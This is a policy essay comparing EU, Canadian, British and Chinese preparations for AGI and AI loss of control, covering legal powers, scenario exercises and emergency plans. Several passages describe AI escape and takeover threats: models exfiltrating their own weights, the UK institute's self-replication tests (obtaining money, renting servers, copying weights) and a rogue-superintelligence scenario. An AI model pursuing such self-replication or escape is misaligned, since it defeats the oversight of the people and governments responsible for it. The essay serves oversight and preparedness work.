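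*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by independent experts between May and September, covers economic strength, protection from AI-enabled shocks and more resilient public institutions. No EU institution commissioned it, and it leaves out military AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* lists twenty policies chosen to work in five futures, ranging from a plateau in progress to AI that automates its own improvement. In November, the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism published *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, which covers safety, security and human agency.

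Leaders are paying attention to the subject despite the lack of a report, but they have not yet given anyone the job of planning for AGI. In 2025 von der Leyen said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year". In September 2026 she called for pacing frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026), and in November heads of government discussed the technology's risks (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026).

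### Europe's legal powers

Unlike the United States, the EU has a law that governs frontier models directly, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce it against the models' developers. The Commission can demand information, require access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce risks, fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and take the model off the European market. A panel of 60 scientists advises on which models pose systemic risks and can formally alert the AI Office to a danger. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reported the panel's appointment in June.

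A voluntary EU code explains how companies can comply, and it explicitly covers loss of control. Most of the leading American developers have signed it. Companies must report within five days if a model copies its own weights out of their systems, and within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. These are perhaps the most detailed published rules on loss of control, but they apply to companies and include little about what governments would do after receiving a report.

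These powers also apply only within the EU. If the EU took a model off the European market, the company could still run it in California. The act may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. And if the US government forbade a company to share a model with foreigners while the EU demanded access to it, the company would have to break one law or the other, and most American companies would probably obey the US government.

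The Commission seems well aware of this. On 7 July, a week after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, it published European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who gets frontier AI. The plan promises:

- a blueprint, by the end of 2026, for how developers should give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities
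- a secure platform, also by the end of 2026, where power companies and others can test such models without risk to real systems
- a European centre for evaluating models, some time in 2027.

The blueprint should include contingency measures for when a company or a foreign government withdraws a model, as had just happened. But it will place no new obligations on developers, so a company could ignore it. Being able to inspect a model for compliance also doesn't mean being able to give it to a hospital that wants to find its own security flaws.

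### Canada's five scenarios

Canada brought its security officials into discussions of AGI earlier than most countries. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa with the think tank CIGI. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. Several said they had never seen these groups discuss the subject together.

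*AI National Security Scenarios*, the resulting report by Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, describes how the organisers combined five possible rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. From these 30 combinations, they chose five scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than today's, but reliable and widely used | Misuse by criminals and terrorists, unrest over lost jobs |
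| Precarious Precipice | Highly capable agents, perhaps one breakthrough short of AGI | Arms races, loss of human expertise, a sudden jump to AGI |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | War through miscalculation |
| Hyperpower | A single superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny, or a nuclear strike to prevent it |
| Rogue ASI | A superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction |

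The organisers favoured extreme futures because they thought governments neglect them. They left out a world with stable AGI because they expected AGI to turn into superintelligence almost immediately. This large assumption explains why three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence. They also thought it very unlikely that people could control a superintelligence by 2030, but included two scenarios in which people do, because some companies are counting on it.

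The report's main finding is that governments must prepare for all of these futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years, partly because, it argues, even a 5 percent chance would be too high to ignore. But a plan's value also depends on how much loss it would prevent, and a Canadian plan may not prevent much. The report says that once a rogue superintelligence exists, it is probably too late to stop it. Preventing one would require the United States and China to agree, whatever Canada planned.

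Canada's dependence was clearest when participants compared an American superintelligence with a Chinese one. Some called the Chinese version the worst thing that could happen, and nobody named a benefit. They were less worried about an American version because the United States is an ally. When asked what would happen if that changed, some suggested hoping to be on its good side, which is a weak contingency plan.

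The report separates "no regrets" measures from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one possible future. The first group includes reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and keeping offline copies of essential knowledge in case the internet has to be shut down. The second includes citizen defence brigades and ways to switch off a superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to start on both groups. Starting seems right for bets that need few resources, such as drafting an agreement that the AI powers could join later, but hard to justify for citizen defence brigades.

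In the Precarious Precipice scenario, AI agents in 2030 complete software tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. Public models could already do this by November 2026, though the scenario's millions of humanoid robots have not appeared. Officials who set the scenario aside because it described the end of the decade should revisit it.

Canada launched an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The government's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. In an emergency the cabinet could use the Emergencies Act, as it did against truck blockades in 2022, but the act's powers would cover only people, companies and computers in Canada.

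### What Britain can see

Google DeepMind is based in London, although it belongs to an American company. The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million and in 2025 promised it another £240 million. Exemptions from normal civil service pay and hiring rules helped the institute recruit leading researchers within months. Negele and colleagues estimate that the institute and the rest of the science department had at least 300 people working on AI policy and tracking the technology's progress.

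The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, tries to defeat their safeguards, and looks for signs that they could escape control. Its self-replication tests cover separate steps, such as obtaining money, renting a server and copying model weights onto it. In December 2025 it reported that the best models' success rate on the self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent. The tests were simplified, and passing them doesn't mean that a model could spread in the real world or would try to.

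One British team does work similar to what RAND wants done in Washington. It studies where AI might be heading, tracks warning signs and briefs senior officials. This gives Britain a good chance of understanding a dangerous model, if it can get access to one.

The institute relies on companies' cooperation and cannot require them to provide a model. While developers were willing, Britain got wide access to American models before their release. The September 2026 reports about OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that this access may be ending. The institute can still test frontier models, since its hacking tests prompted the NCSC's warning of 1 December, but testing a model after release gives much less warning than testing it before. The government promised in July 2024 to impose requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

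### British planning for loss of control

Britain has published scenarios but no dedicated plan for AGI or loss of control. Before the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Government Office for Science described five scenarios for 2030. In one, "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a system becomes so capable that nobody can evaluate it fully. The office wrote the scenarios to help officials test policies, and did not set out who would do what if such a system appeared.

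Britain's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, covers sudden emergencies such as pandemics and power grid failures. Since 2023 the government has mostly treated AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that makes other risks worse. That makes sense for job losses or disinformation, but loss of control could happen within days. Plans for cyberattacks and blackouts would cover some of the damage, but not whether ministers should ask an American company to shut down a model that British hospitals were using.

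British ministers have strong domestic emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage and existing laws aren't enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Ministers could probably use them to shut down a data centre in the UK, but not one abroad. They didn't use these powers even during the Covid pandemic, so a first use against AI would raise many untested questions.

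The classified assessment may say much more, and the government may have unpublished plans. But local authorities, hospitals and power companies would have to carry out much of any response, and most of them don't have access to secret plans.

### Emergency planning in China

China differs in having leading developers of its own and a government with far more power over them. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their models. This review gives officials an established way to stop a release, though much of it concerns forbidden political content and it doesn't test for AGI. A 2017 law also requires organisations to help with intelligence work when asked.

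China's national emergency response plan, which the Communist Party and the government revised in February 2025, lists AI security alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China should build systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards has since issued guidance on handling emergencies at generative AI services. Rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, compared with 72 hours under the 2022 American law.

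Chinese officials have also written about loss of control. The standards committee's 2024 framework for AI safety said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people, which is similar to what Western safety researchers worry about. The framework doesn't say when this might happen, and the public documents don't set out what Beijing would do about an AI that had escaped.

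China has put AI into its general emergency system more explicitly than Britain has. It is unclear how well this would work, because local officials in authoritarian systems sometimes hide bad news from their superiors, as officials in Wuhan did at the start of the Covid outbreak. A one-hour reporting deadline doesn't help if the officials who must meet it are afraid of being blamed.

### Do China's leaders think AGI is near?

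There is little public sign that China's leaders are planning for AGI. In April 2023 a Politburo meeting chaired by Xi Jinping told officials to pay attention to developing general AI and to guarding against its risks. This shows that the idea had reached the top of the party, but the instruction was not a forecast, and the Chinese phrase for "general AI" is as ambiguous as the one in the 2017 plan.

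China's more recent plans focus on using AI. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but no date for AGI. Negele and colleagues likewise find that Chinese official statements emphasize winning a race less, and economic benefits more, than American ones do.

A government that expected AGI within two years would probably gather its computing power in one place, stop its best laboratories from publishing, and give less priority to putting AI into household appliances. Chinese laboratories were still releasing strong, publicly downloadable models in 2026. This is some evidence that China was not running a crash programme to build AGI, and it is better evidence than official speeches because releasing a strong model lets rivals use it.

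China's published policy does not appear to assume that AGI is imminent, but outsiders should be only moderately confident that it reflects what Beijing is doing or what its leaders believe. Beijing could be running a secret project alongside the public policy, and it would keep quiet about AGI whether or not it had one. Xi's private expectations are mostly guesswork, and China's leaders may disagree among themselves or change their minds after one impressive demonstration.

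### How the four compare

| | Access to leading models | Legal powers over developers | Published plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Late for at least one leading American model, with its own evaluation centre due in 2027 | Strong on paper since August 2026, but only for the European market | Rules for companies on loss of control and measures being drafted for lost access, but no AGI plan |
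| Canada | Depends on companies and allies | No AI law for frontier models, only general emergency powers | Workshop scenarios, which are not government policy |
| United Kingdom | Good until 2026, now less certain before release | Voluntary testing, plus general emergency powers at home | Scenarios and a risk assessment, but no dedicated plan |
| China | Full legal reach over its own developers, but only released or stolen versions of American models | Very strong at home | AI named in the national emergency plan, with nothing public on AGI |

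None of the four has published a plan for the arrival of AGI, and neither has the United States. Unlike an American plan, a European, Canadian or British plan would have to cover how to get information and help from a foreign company that may be under orders not to talk.

Britain and the EU could help each other evaluate AI models. Britain has experienced testers who may be losing early access to models, while the European Commission can demand access but won't have its own evaluation centre until 2027. The AI Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and some could come from the British institute if the two sides agree on how to protect the companies' secrets.
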